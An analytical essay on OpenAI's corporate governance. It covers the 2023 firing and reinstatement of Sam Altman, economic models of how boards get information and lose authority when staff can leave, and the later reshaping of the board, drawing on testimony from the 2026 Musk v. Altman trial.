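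The quality of the evidence can't explain the timing of the reversal. The directors agreed to take Altman back on 21 November, seventeen days before WilmerHale started work. By then nobody had refuted the memo, and few people had read it. The nature of the complaint probably hurt the board's case more than any gap in the proof. Altman was accused of keeping the board from supervising him, and only the board needed to supervise him, so investors had no comparable grievance. Evidence of theft or fraud might have made Microsoft hesitate to hire him, but OpenAI had told staff in another memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance.

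The directors' formal power worked every time they used it. They removed Altman, took the chair from Brockman, appointed Murati and then replaced her with Shear against the wishes of OpenAI's largest investor. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three could have outvoted him. But they could not make anyone work for the chief executive they had chosen. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior loses real authority because she knows too little, but OpenAI's directors lost it to people who could leave.

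The order of events mostly supports this explanation. The directors held out against the investors through Sunday night, when they appointed Shear. Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit. Yet early on Monday she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board was close to resigning because Sutskever had signed the employees' letter. The deal followed on Tuesday, after almost the whole staff had signed too. Nothing new had come out about Altman's conduct. However, the directors had reportedly been ready to resign on Saturday, before there was a letter, so it may have settled a question that already divided them. Murati's texts are also her own reading of the directors' mood, at a time when she wanted them gone.

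Better preparation might have made the dismissal less damaging. If Murati had publicly confirmed her part in it on Friday afternoon, and the directors had offered two or three verified examples to support their decision, fewer employees might have signed the letter threatening to leave, and Sutskever might have stood by the decision. Microsoft's offer would still have been there, because Nadella feared that OpenAI's employees would leave en masse and had arranged for Microsoft to hire them if they did. Toner may well have been right that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission. But in November 2023, its collapse would have sent most of its researchers to Microsoft, where they could have continued the same work under Altman, without a board above him responsible for that mission.

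## Boards that rely on executives for information and technical judgment

Long before OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, its board had trouble finding out what the company was doing. Tasha McCauley, who became a director in 2018, said in her deposition that she was at first "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit structure that could resist pressure from investors. But according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the structure needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed.

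A part-time board has few ways of learning about a laboratory. Management writes most of the board's papers, largely sets its agenda and answers its questions. Employees sometimes approach a director privately, at some risk to themselves. A board can also have its own experts, as members or paid advisers. OpenAI's outside directors relied heavily on management and, in the end, on two unhappy executives. Ilya Sutskever believed that Helen Toner lived at least part of the time in Washington, D.C., and he saw McCauley at the offices about as often as the board met. He thought both had some familiarity with OpenAI's operations but found it hard to say how much. OpenAI's lawyer drew out these answers, presumably to make the directors look out of touch, but they also help explain why the directors depended on others for information.

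### Why a chief executive tells a strict board less

Directors both advise and monitor a chief executive. Adams and Ferreira (2007) modeled the conflict between these jobs in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. A chief executive who reveals what he knows gets better advice, but the board can then monitor him more closely. Since independent directors are tougher monitors, he may be reluctant to tell them much. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management.

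In simplified form, let A be the value to the chief executive of the better advice he gets from an informed board, and L his loss when the board overrules him. Let p be the chance that an informed board overrules him, and q the chance that an uninformed one does. He shares what he knows if

A ≥ (p − q) × L

Suppose an executive gains 10 from the advice of a fully informed board and loses 50 if the board overrules him. A friendly board overrules him 15 percent of the time if it knows everything and 5 percent if it doesn't. By keeping it informed he gains 10 and loses 5 on average, so he does. A strict board would overrule him 45 percent of the time if he kept it informed and 10 percent if he didn't. Keeping it informed would lose him 17.5 on average, so he keeps quiet. The strict board therefore overrules him less often than the friendly one, 10 percent of the time rather than 15, and gives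 him worse advice.

The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model also had reasons to keep his superior ignorant. The prospect of useful advice gives an executive a reason to share information with the board, but that reason is probably weak at an AI company. The chief executive already employs some of the best researchers in the field, and he may not expect to learn much about a new model from a few part-time outsiders. If their advice is worth only 2 to him, he would tell even the friendly board in the example nothing. He would confide only in a board whose knowledge raised his risk of being overruled by four percentage points or less, and a board that poses so little threat to him can't do much to enforce the company's commitments.

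A company could ask some directors to advise the chief executive and others to monitor him. He would talk freely to the advisers only if he trusted them not to tell the monitors what he said, so the monitors would be no better informed than before.

A chief executive's pay also affects how openly he shares information with the board. In *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?*, Adams and Ferreira (2009) find that his ownership stake and the private benefits of his job have opposite effects on his willingness to share it. The likely reason is that an owner profits from good advice, while an executive who enjoys running things his own way loses more when the board interferes. An ordinary company could make its chief executive more open by giving him shares. A mission board can't rely on this, because the shares also give him a financial reason not to admit that a product should wait.

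The risk of dismissal can also deter a chief executive from withholding information from the board. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive for what they saw as a lack of candor but then had to reinstate him, which probably weakened that deterrent for future chief executives.

### When the law added outsiders

The effect of outside directors is hard to measure because companies choose their own boards. If struggling companies tend to add outsiders, the outsiders will look like the cause of the trouble. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoids much of this problem by using a change in the law. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and related rules forced some American companies to appoint more outside directors. The study tracks how these companies performed. It uses the number of stock analysts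 following each company, and the agreement and accuracy of their forecasts, to estimate how hard it was for an outsider to learn about the company.

The study found that adding outside directors improved performance at companies where information was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get. Averaging across all companies would mix these opposite effects, which may be why earlier research had found no convincing evidence that outside directors helped. The study also found that companies tended to choose their boards as if they already understood this.

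An AI laboratory is almost certainly one of the companies that are hard for outsiders to understand. Its most important product may not be public, its competitors want the same information as its directors, and few people outside the industry can interpret its test results. But the study measured financial performance, which is not what a mission board is for, so a board that delayed a profitable but dangerous model would look like a failure in these data. The study's theoretical explanation, that poorly informed directors may push a company in the wrong direction, would apply to a mission too, because a director who doesn't understand a model is about as likely to block a safe release as to approve a dangerous one.

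### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

Toner's best-known complaint, from a 2024 interview, is that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", which *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* quoted in its headline (Hetzner, 2024). Two years later she told the jury much the same, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. She said she had seen screenshots of the chatbot and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. She had also come to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board do its job.

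Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about its release without any communication with the board. She now works for Elon Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she isn't a neutral witness in Musk's lawsuit. But she was not one of the directors who dismissed Altman, and she sent him a message of support afterwards. Her account makes it hard to dismiss the complaint as something Altman's opponents made up later. It is less clear whether Altman did anything wrong, because chief executives don't clear every product with the board, and ChatGPT may not have seemed especially important before its release.

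The complaints about safety reviews are more serious. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee, the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed new models. In the winter of 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's board that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman didn't tell the board. A director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it, according to Windows Central's summary of Keach Hagey's reporting in the Wall Street Journal. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also testified that the Indian release came before the committee had evaluated the model, according to NeuronFeed. Her testimony supports the claim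 that Microsoft skipped the review, but not the claim that Altman knowingly hid it.

The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invested in young AI companies. OpenAI's investors would not share in the fund's profits. Altman said that he didn't benefit from the fund and that he held it temporarily, for tax reasons. The blogger thezvi, who defends the dismissal in *OpenAI #12*, a summary of Hagey's article, says Altman had not told the board of the arrangement. Zilis was worried that OpenAI was considering a deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company that had no official product yet and in which both Altman and Greg Brockman had invested.

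Altman also allegedly misled directors about each other. Hagey found that he had told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board because of an article Toner had published that October. According to thezvi's summary, McCauley had not said this, and *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports the same allegation from the trial. Sutskever had supported Toner's removal at one point, and if the allegation is true, Altman may have won that support with a false report. Directors who seldom met could easily have heard each other's views through the chief executive.

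Altman replied under oath on 12 May 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed Sutskever, Mira Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had said that Altman lied to them or misled them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, citing instead miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He said that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and recused himself where appropriate. When Molo asked whether he had deceived people he worked with, Altman avoided a direct answer before saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

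OpenAI has relied mostly on the WilmerHale review, whose published summary also refers to a breakdown in trust but discusses none of these incidents. At Sutskever's deposition, the company's lawyer concentrated on how little the directors had verified. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the GPT-4 enhancements. The safety committee's records would probably show whether it had approved all three. Miscommunication might explain one wrong number, but it is a weaker explanation for several incidents in which the board always knew less than it should have. However, the directors had a strong incentive to choose incidents that supported their decision.

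### Insiders as the board's source

Toner testified that the removal began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman's honesty. The directors then asked him for evidence. Sutskever recalled that it was most likely Adam D'Angelo who asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a memo on Altman and a similar one criticizing Brockman. The outside directors therefore got their evidence from people who worked with Altman every day.

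Murati had already found that complaining to the board was risky. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, she had complained to the board about Altman's management, including that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. Altman then brought the head of human resources to his one-on-one meetings with Murati until she told him that she wouldn't share her feedback with the board. Sutskever's memo described subtle retaliation against her, but he never asked the HR executive about the meetings. If this account is right, Altman had nearly cut off one of the board's few independent sources of information without dismissing anyone.

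McCauley said the directors were hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied the dishonesty they saw in Altman. That would make the staff a less reliable check on what he said. Asking more people about a story also makes it more likely that the chief executive will hear of it, and these directors were trying to keep their inquiry secret. Without investigators of their own, it would have been hard for them to both protect their sources and test the evidence.

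One allegation about GPT-4 Turbo reached the board through several people. Murati told Sutskever that, according to Altman, the legal department had said the model didn't need to go through the safety committee. Sutskever passed this on to the directors with her screenshots. He hadn't spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer concerned, and in 2025 he admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the committee. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, the company's top lawyer denied having said it. His denial makes the allegation more credible, but the directors would have been in a stronger position if they had asked him themselves.

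Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman, but Murati testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive, Khaleej Times reported, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification after they removed him. Robertson and colleagues also quote her saying that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She might well have agreed with every complaint in the memo and still thought dismissal was the wrong remedy. The directors seem to have taken her evidence as support for dismissing him.

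Insiders also have a financial stake in the company they report on. Sutskever estimated in 2026 that his share of OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He testified that he hadn't worried about losing his equity during the crisis, and nothing suggests that money changed his mind. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying the lawyers who represented him at his deposition, because he didn't know who else would be. Most employees can't afford to lose as much as he could, and an engineer with most of her savings in company shares has more to fear if what she tells a director delays a product.

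### Judging whether a model is safe

A director can check the minutes to see whether a committee approved a model, but no such record shows whether the model is safe. Toner told the jury that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", meaning that developers try things and see what happens, so no clear-cut test for safety exists. She said the safety committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

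Technical judgment is harder for a board to obtain than facts, even when everyone is honest. If testers fail to get dangerous help out of a model, the model may be harmless, or they may not have tried hard enough. To interpret the result, a director has to know how much work went into the test and what a more determined user might manage. The people best able to tell her usually built the model, want to release it and hold shares in the company. Honest experts may also disagree, and she may be unable to tell who is right.

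David Schizer, the former law school dean whom Musk's side paid to testify, suggested a partial way around this dependence. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board couldn't accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. When OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that he knew nothing about AI technology, he answered that he didn't need to in order to judge a board's responsibilities. He is right that directors without technical training can check whether the company followed its own procedure. But if the review was slapdash, they will learn only that it took place.

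Boards have tried several ways of getting better technical judgment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Sutskever, was a director and understood the technology better than the outside directors could. But he worked under Altman and had quarreled with him, so the outside directors could not easily separate his expert opinion from his grievance. When he changed sides, they lost their expert. The joint safety committee gave the board a procedure to rely on, but two companies that wanted to sell the models ran it, and the board heard about its decisions from Altman.

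OpenAI also employed specialists in the questions a mission board should ask. Campbell worked on its AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them. The Superalignment Team worked on keeping AI under human control. She testified that the company had disbanded both by the time she left at the end of 2024, although their members could look for other jobs there. A board that relies on the company's own safety researchers can lose them in a reorganization, though nothing she said suggests that management disbanded the teams to keep the board ignorant. Campbell was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

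Outside evaluators can give a board a second opinion, though they too depend on the company for access. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee now has a veto over safety-related decisions (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*), which it can use to demand evidence even from executives who don't value its advice. But the committee still has to recognize weak tests. It could do that more easily with a few technical staff of its own, who could rerun the most important tests and whose jobs the chief executive couldn't cut.

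## When the removed executive can take the staff elsewhere

Even a board with all the information it needs can be unable to dismiss its chief executive, because the staff may leave with him. OpenAI's directors seem to have given that risk little thought. According to Fortune (2023), Toner said afterwards that they had meant to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. Whether a dismissal strengthens a company depends on how many people leave and where they go.

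### How many departures a board can afford

Let m0 be the value to the mission of keeping the present chief executive, and m1 the value of a successor if all the staff stay. Both start from zero, which stands for a world without the company. Let f be the fraction of staff who leave for a rival, and L the loss to the mission if everyone does. A removal is then worth m1 − L × f, and the board should carry it out only if

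f < (m1 − m0) / L

Suppose the mission is worth 40 under the present chief executive and 60 under a successor, and L is 100. Removing the executive is then worthwhile only if less than 20 percent of the staff leave. If a tenth leave, the mission is worth 50 after the removal, and the board was right to go ahead. If half leave, it is worth 10, and the board should have kept the executive.

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so a 20 percent limit on departures would have meant 154 people. The letter threatening to leave was signed by 97 percent. If all of them had gone, the removal in this example would have been worth −37, because a rival with no duty to the mission would have had the team. To justify the removal, the successor would have to be worth more than 137 instead of 60. The example's values are invented, but no plausible ones would make a loss of 97 percent acceptable.

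A headcount is a crude measure of f. Losing the people who train the models would hurt an AI company far more than losing the same number of salespeople, so a few dozen departures could exceed the limit. L also depends on where people go. It is smaller if they scatter among many companies, or join one with its own safety commitments, than if they regroup under the same chief executive at a company without a mission board. That may be one reason the directors were open to a merger with Anthropic. But Microsoft had gained the right to approve any merger through its 2019 investment, according to documents described by the technology news site GeekWire, so it could presumably have blocked this one.

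A chief executive with a loyal staff benefits from this arithmetic long before anyone proposes to remove him. If half the staff would follow him, the board in the example should keep him until his value to the mission falls from 40 to below 10. He doesn't need to threaten anyone, because directors who can guess f will restrain themselves. They may be captured without noticing it, and to an outsider they would simply look satisfied with him.

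The calculation changes once the board has dismissed the executive. If he returns with his critics gone from the board, he is probably worth less to the mission than he was before, say 25 instead of 40, and the limit rises to 35 percent. Directors who have already dismissed someone should therefore hold out against more departures than they would have risked at the start. This makes the OpenAI board's stubbornness over that weekend easier to defend, although 35 percent is still far below the 97 percent of staff who threatened to leave.

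### What made leaving easy

In 2023, OpenAI's employees held "profit participation units", claims on the company's future profits, instead of ordinary shares. Many were about to sell some of these units. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the sale, led by Thrive Capital, was in its final stages. *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) estimated that key employees held units worth $10 million or more at about the sale price. The buyers had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) considered the deal almost certain to fail unless Altman came back.

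The sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back, but not in itself a reason to work for Microsoft. It did make staying under another chief executive much less attractive, and more so with each colleague who seemed likely to go, since the units would lose value as staff left. An engineer who would stay if most of her team stayed might leave if most of them were leaving, so departures of this kind need not stop at 20 percent. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead, with investors due to buy up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. It closed at the $86 billion valuation.

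People who leave an AI laboratory together usually have to start again without a model, computers or money. Microsoft could supply all three. It had the right to use the weights of GPT-4, the numbers that make up the trained model, and planned to buy more than 400,000 specialized chips the following year. Patel and Nishball estimated that a start-up would have set Altman's team back by more than a year, while moving to Microsoft would set it back only four to six months, even without OpenAI's training data and code. These figures are rough, because they wrote in the middle of the crisis and treated the move as already settled. But Satya Nadella said publicly at the time that Microsoft had full access to everything it needed. OpenAI had given Microsoft that access in return for money and computing power, which helped make Microsoft the company best placed to hire OpenAI's staff.

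Microsoft also prepared to pay OpenAI's employees. By Saturday evening its lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to register it on Monday morning, GeekWire found. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, texted Altman and Nadella an estimate of what it would cost to pay employees for their equity. It came to $25 billion, or $29 billion with Ilya Sutskever's vested stake, according to Siegler's *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*. The lower figure is more than $30 million per employee and nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

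Nadella testified that he didn't want Altman's group to start a separate company or recruiters to pick off the employees (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of anyone who left OpenAI, and Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, posted that he had never had "so many job offers so quickly". Nadella's motive was largely defensive, but the directors faced the same loss of staff whatever his reasons.

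OpenAI also could not have used non-compete clauses to keep its staff, because California voids almost all agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. It could still have sued over trade secrets, but that threat would have been weaker than usual against Microsoft, which already had a licence to much of what these employees knew.

### Would the signatories have gone?

The directors had some reason to doubt the threat. On 21 November, the day they gave in, they were still willing to test whether employees would quit, according to a person quoted in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023).

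Several current and former employees later told Business Insider that the letter had been a bluff. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarizes their reasons. Microsoft had promised to match their pay but hadn't signed anything, and one employee doubted that it would compensate people for the equity they gave up. Another said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft and called it the slowest of the big companies. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes one employee who admitted that Altman was "not the best CEO" but said that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake.

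Some people also felt pressure to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, agreed that the directors should resign but didn't sign, partly because the letter failed to demand that their replacements be independent. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* reports that he too noted the pressure, and that a large portion of those who refused had left the company within six months. They may have left because they disliked its direction, but an employee deciding whether to sign could easily have foreseen that a refusal might be held against them if Altman returned, while signing carried no such risk. The letter had 738 signatures by late Monday afternoon Eastern time, and few people can have made a considered career decision that quickly.

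On the other hand, Greg Brockman and three senior researchers had resigned on Friday, before Microsoft publicly offered anyone a job. In an email that weekend, Microsoft's Kevin Scott described a "whole horde" of employees telling Altman and Brockman that they would resign too. The people who called the letter a bluff did so anonymously, after it had worked. An engineer who would never have joined Microsoft might still have left for Google or a start-up run by Altman.

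The number of signatures therefore overstates f. But if 97 percent signed and the limit is 20 percent, the board could safely have ignored the letter only if nearly four out of five signatories were bluffing. Even with a limit of 35 percent, almost two-thirds of them would have had to stay. Most employees probably wouldn't have moved to Microsoft within the month, but the company had just lost its chief executive, its president and its share sale, and a fifth of the staff, including many of the best researchers, could well have left for somewhere. The directors could find out how many would leave only by letting it happen, and they could not have reassembled the company if they had guessed wrong.

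### Losing the company and keeping the mission

Toner's remark that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission shocked OpenAI's executives, but she was right in principle. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A nonprofit with such a commitment can't treat its own survival as the goal. In the example, losing the whole staff to a rival is worth −40, so the directors should accept that loss if keeping the chief executive would be worse for the mission. Toner and Sutskever seem to have disagreed only about whether November 2023 was such a case.

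However, "destroyed" could mean either that the staff scattered or that they all moved to Microsoft. Suppose L is 50 if they scattered and 100 if they moved. Losing everyone would then be worth 10 in the first case and −40 in the second, so a director could reasonably accept the first outcome and refuse the second.

Toner's testimony in 2026 fits this reasoning. She said that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, Luciano-Adams reported. She also said that it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. In the model's terms, the offer raised both L and f. Sutskever gave a reason that didn't depend on Microsoft. He testified that he signed the letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported.

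Toner gave this account more than two years later, and it makes the directors look good, as people who gave in for the sake of the mission. They were also under other kinds of pressure. A person at a venture fund that had invested in OpenAI told The Irish Times that legal action could come the next day, and Toner accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her reinstate Altman. But the threat of losing the staff is the simplest explanation of why directors who had resisted investors for days settled.

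Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks OpenAI's directors left the mission worse off than if they had never tried to remove Altman. He told Gioino that they "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it", because Altman is still in charge and the board members who cared about safety are gone. That overstates it a little, since Adam D'Angelo voted for the dismissal and kept his seat. Still, a board should consider how much a failed removal would harm the mission before attempting one. If the mission is worth 60 after a successful removal, 25 after a failed one and 40 if the board does nothing, the directors need a better than 43 percent chance of success to justify trying. OpenAI's directors could have estimated that chance better by asking beforehand who else would be ready to hire the staff.

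### Leaving after 2023

Microsoft soon carried out a similar plan with another company's consent. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of the AI company Inflection, and much of his team, in a deal worth $650 million. Siegler infers that the plan for OpenAI led to a series of such deals. Google hired Noam Shazeer from the chatbot company Character.AI, Meta hired Alexandr Wang from Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Nvidia made a similar deal for $20 billion. The buyer typically hires the leaders and key engineers, licenses the technology and compensates the investors, but leaves the company in existence.

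The boards in these cases agreed to the deals and their shareholders got money, so they weren't resisting a departing executive. A mission board would be in a worse position, because paying investors does nothing for the public the mission is supposed to benefit. Directors can refuse a merger, and an attorney general can challenge the sale of a charity's assets, but neither can stop employees from resigning. Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation did not keep its team together.

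The two OpenAI executives who had supplied the case against Altman left more quietly. Sutskever left about six months after the crisis and started Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that planned to build only a safe superintelligent system. Mira Murati left later in 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab. Both recruited former colleagues, but most of OpenAI's staff stayed. Neither founder could offer hundreds of people immediate jobs, equity to replace what they would lose, and the computers to continue the same work. Without such an offer, f stays small even when the people leaving are famous.

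The companies Sutskever and Murati founded then lost people to richer ones. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, joined Meta in 2025, and in January 2026 two co-founders of Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI. According to Gioino, Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter also point out that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their companies an enforcer with power over investors. Researchers who leave a laboratory over safety concerns don't necessarily rebuild its safeguards elsewhere, so a board that expects them to will underestimate L.

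### Richer staff and looser contracts

OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, nearly ten times the price in the 2023 sale. If the $25 billion estimate covered roughly 29 percent of the company at the 2023 price, and employees still held that share, another company would need about $250 billion to make them the same promise. New investors have probably diluted that share, but even half the sum would deter nearly every company. OpenAI also has several thousand employees now, so it would be harder to get almost all of them to agree over a weekend.

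Wealth affects employees' willingness to protest differently from their willingness to leave. Those with more to lose from a falling share price have more reason to sign a letter against any decision that might lower it, including a decision to delay a dangerous model. But those whose shares haven't vested would also give up more by resigning. If OpenAI lists on the stock market, as people expected in May, employees will no longer depend on the company to arrange sales, so firing an executive could lower the price of their shares but not cancel their chance to sell. They would then have less reason to panic, and could more easily afford to quit.

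OpenAI's new contracts with Microsoft probably help OpenAI's board a little. In 2023, according to Patel and Nishball, Microsoft had made most of its investment in computing credits and might have held back some of the capacity it planned for OpenAI. By May 2026, GeekWire reported, OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider and Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive. A board that quarreled with Microsoft would have other suppliers. But Microsoft kept its licence, so a team that moved there could still use some of the technology it had left behind. Each other company that obtains a licence would give such a team another place to go.

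Microsoft also holds 27 percent of OpenAI, which has agreed to spend $250 billion on its cloud services. It would lose a great deal if OpenAI's staff left, but that may not deter it from hiring them. It had a great deal to lose in 2023 too, when it prepared to hire them because it feared that competitors would otherwise. "We wanted to hang on to the band," Nadella told the jury, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

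A repeat of 2023, in which nearly all staff promise to follow the removed executive to a single employer, therefore looks less likely than it was. A smaller move is easier to imagine, because deals for a company's leaders and best engineers have become routine and a buyer need not match the equity of people it doesn't want. If f measures what people contribute, losing a hundred researchers might exceed the board's limit. The directors might not get a letter warning them, since recruiters negotiate with people privately and one at a time.

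## Who chose OpenAI's directors after the crisis

Three of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman gave up their seats in the settlement that brought him back. Choosing replacement directors is a less visible way to weaken a board than withholding information or threatening to leave, because it works before the new directors make any decisions.

### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

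Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied appointments at American companies in the mid-1990s. They counted a chief executive as involved if he sat on the committee that nominated directors, or if the company had no such committee. Companies with an involved chief executive appointed fewer independent outsiders and more "gray" ones, who had a conflict of interest such as a business relationship with the company. When these companies appointed independent directors, their share prices reacted significantly less favorably than other companies' did. Investors apparently expected weaker oversight from directors the chief executive had helped to choose.

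American stock exchanges later adopted rules that greatly reduced the chief executive's direct role in nominations. But he still at least approves the list of candidates, as Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, point out, and shareholders almost always vote it in. They therefore looked at dates instead of committee seats. Their measure is

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office / all directors

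In a sample of large, mid-sized and small listed American companies from 1996 to 2010, an average of 47% of a board's directors had joined after the current chief executive took office.

Where co-option was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. An increase of one standard deviation in co-option weakened the link between performance and dismissal by about two-thirds. Co-opted boards also paid chief executives more, without tying the pay more closely to results.

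The proportion of independent directors, the usual measure of a good board, explained little of this. Independent directors who joined under the current chief executive were also weak monitors. The ones who made a difference were already on the board when he arrived and had generally hired him. They held only 35 percent of seats on average.

A chief executive who is already secure might be able to pack his board, so co-option could be a result of his power rather than its cause. Coles and colleagues tested this with the exchange rules of 2002, which forced some companies to add independent directors. These directors counted as co-opted because they joined after the chief executive, so the rules raised co-option for reasons unrelated to how each company was doing. Most of the findings held. Because companies often disguise dismissals, the study counted every chief executive who left before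 the age of 60 as forced out, which is its weakest point.

According to *The bright side of co‐opted boards*, however, companies with co-opted directors innovate more, apparently because a chief executive who is hard to dismiss can risk failure. This is little comfort for a mission board, which exists partly to make its chief executive hesitate. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* reviews evidence on both sides. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, link co-opted boards to defences that keep outsiders from buying a company and replacing its managers. No buyer can take over OpenAI against its nonprofit's wishes anyway, so more depends on its board.

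### Seat by seat since November 2023

Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined the board through the settlement of 21 November 2023. The outgoing directors and Altman must both at least have found them acceptable, because the directors held the legal power to elect successors and Altman, backed by most of the staff, could refuse to return. OpenAI didn't explain who had first proposed the two men when it announced a larger board the following March. The old board's main gain from the settlement was probably that Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

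In March 2024 OpenAI announced that Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo had been elected to the board and that Altman was returning to it. All three newcomers had run or advised large organizations, and each sat on the board of at least one other company. Business customers seem to have liked the change, judging by one industry analyst, Scott Bickley. He told CIO Dive that "adults are now running the company", in place of "the odd group of academics and technologists". Those academics and technologists had been the board's only outsiders with a background in AI policy or technology. The larger board also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees, which could give directors information that doesn't pass through management.

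The table shows everyone who has served since the settlement, with their positions in November 2026.

| Director | Background | Joined | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Head of Quora | Before the crisis | Both boards |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Formerly of Salesforce, now runs the AI company Sierra | November 2023 | Both boards |
| Lawrence Summers | Economist | November 2023 | Left by mid-2026 |
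| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Returned March 2024 | Both boards |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Both boards |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 | Both boards |
| Fidji Simo | Head of Instacart | March 2024 | Left by mid-2026, after becoming an OpenAI executive |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | 2024 | Both boards |
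| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist | 2024 | Foundation only |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | 2025 | Both boards |
| David Vélez | Founder of the digital bank Nubank | July 2026 | Both boards |
| Robin Vince | Head of the bank BNY | July 2026 | Both boards |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | September 2026 | Foundation only |

Simo's move put her under the chief executive she had helped to supervise. Nothing suggests that she was a lenient director because she hoped for the job. But the remaining directors have seen that a board seat can lead to a senior post, which is one of the favours Tirole warns about in his model.

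Several of the other directors resemble Shivdasani and Yermack's gray outsiders. Vélez and Vince run companies that buy enough from OpenAI to be profiled on its website, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who opposed OpenAI's restructuring. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by other critics, adds that Taylor's company Sierra is an OpenAI partner. It also lists D'Angelo, along with Altman and Greg Brockman, as a shareholder in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. So many businesses use OpenAI's products that it would struggle to find prominent executives with no connection to it, but it could appoint more people who aren't executives.

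### Did Altman select the board?

Jesse Fried argues that OpenAI's directors are no more constrained today than they were in 2023, and Gioino paraphrases him as saying that Altman selected the current board. According to OpenAI, the board elects its own members. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo presumably elected the three who joined in March 2024, since Altman wasn't yet a director.

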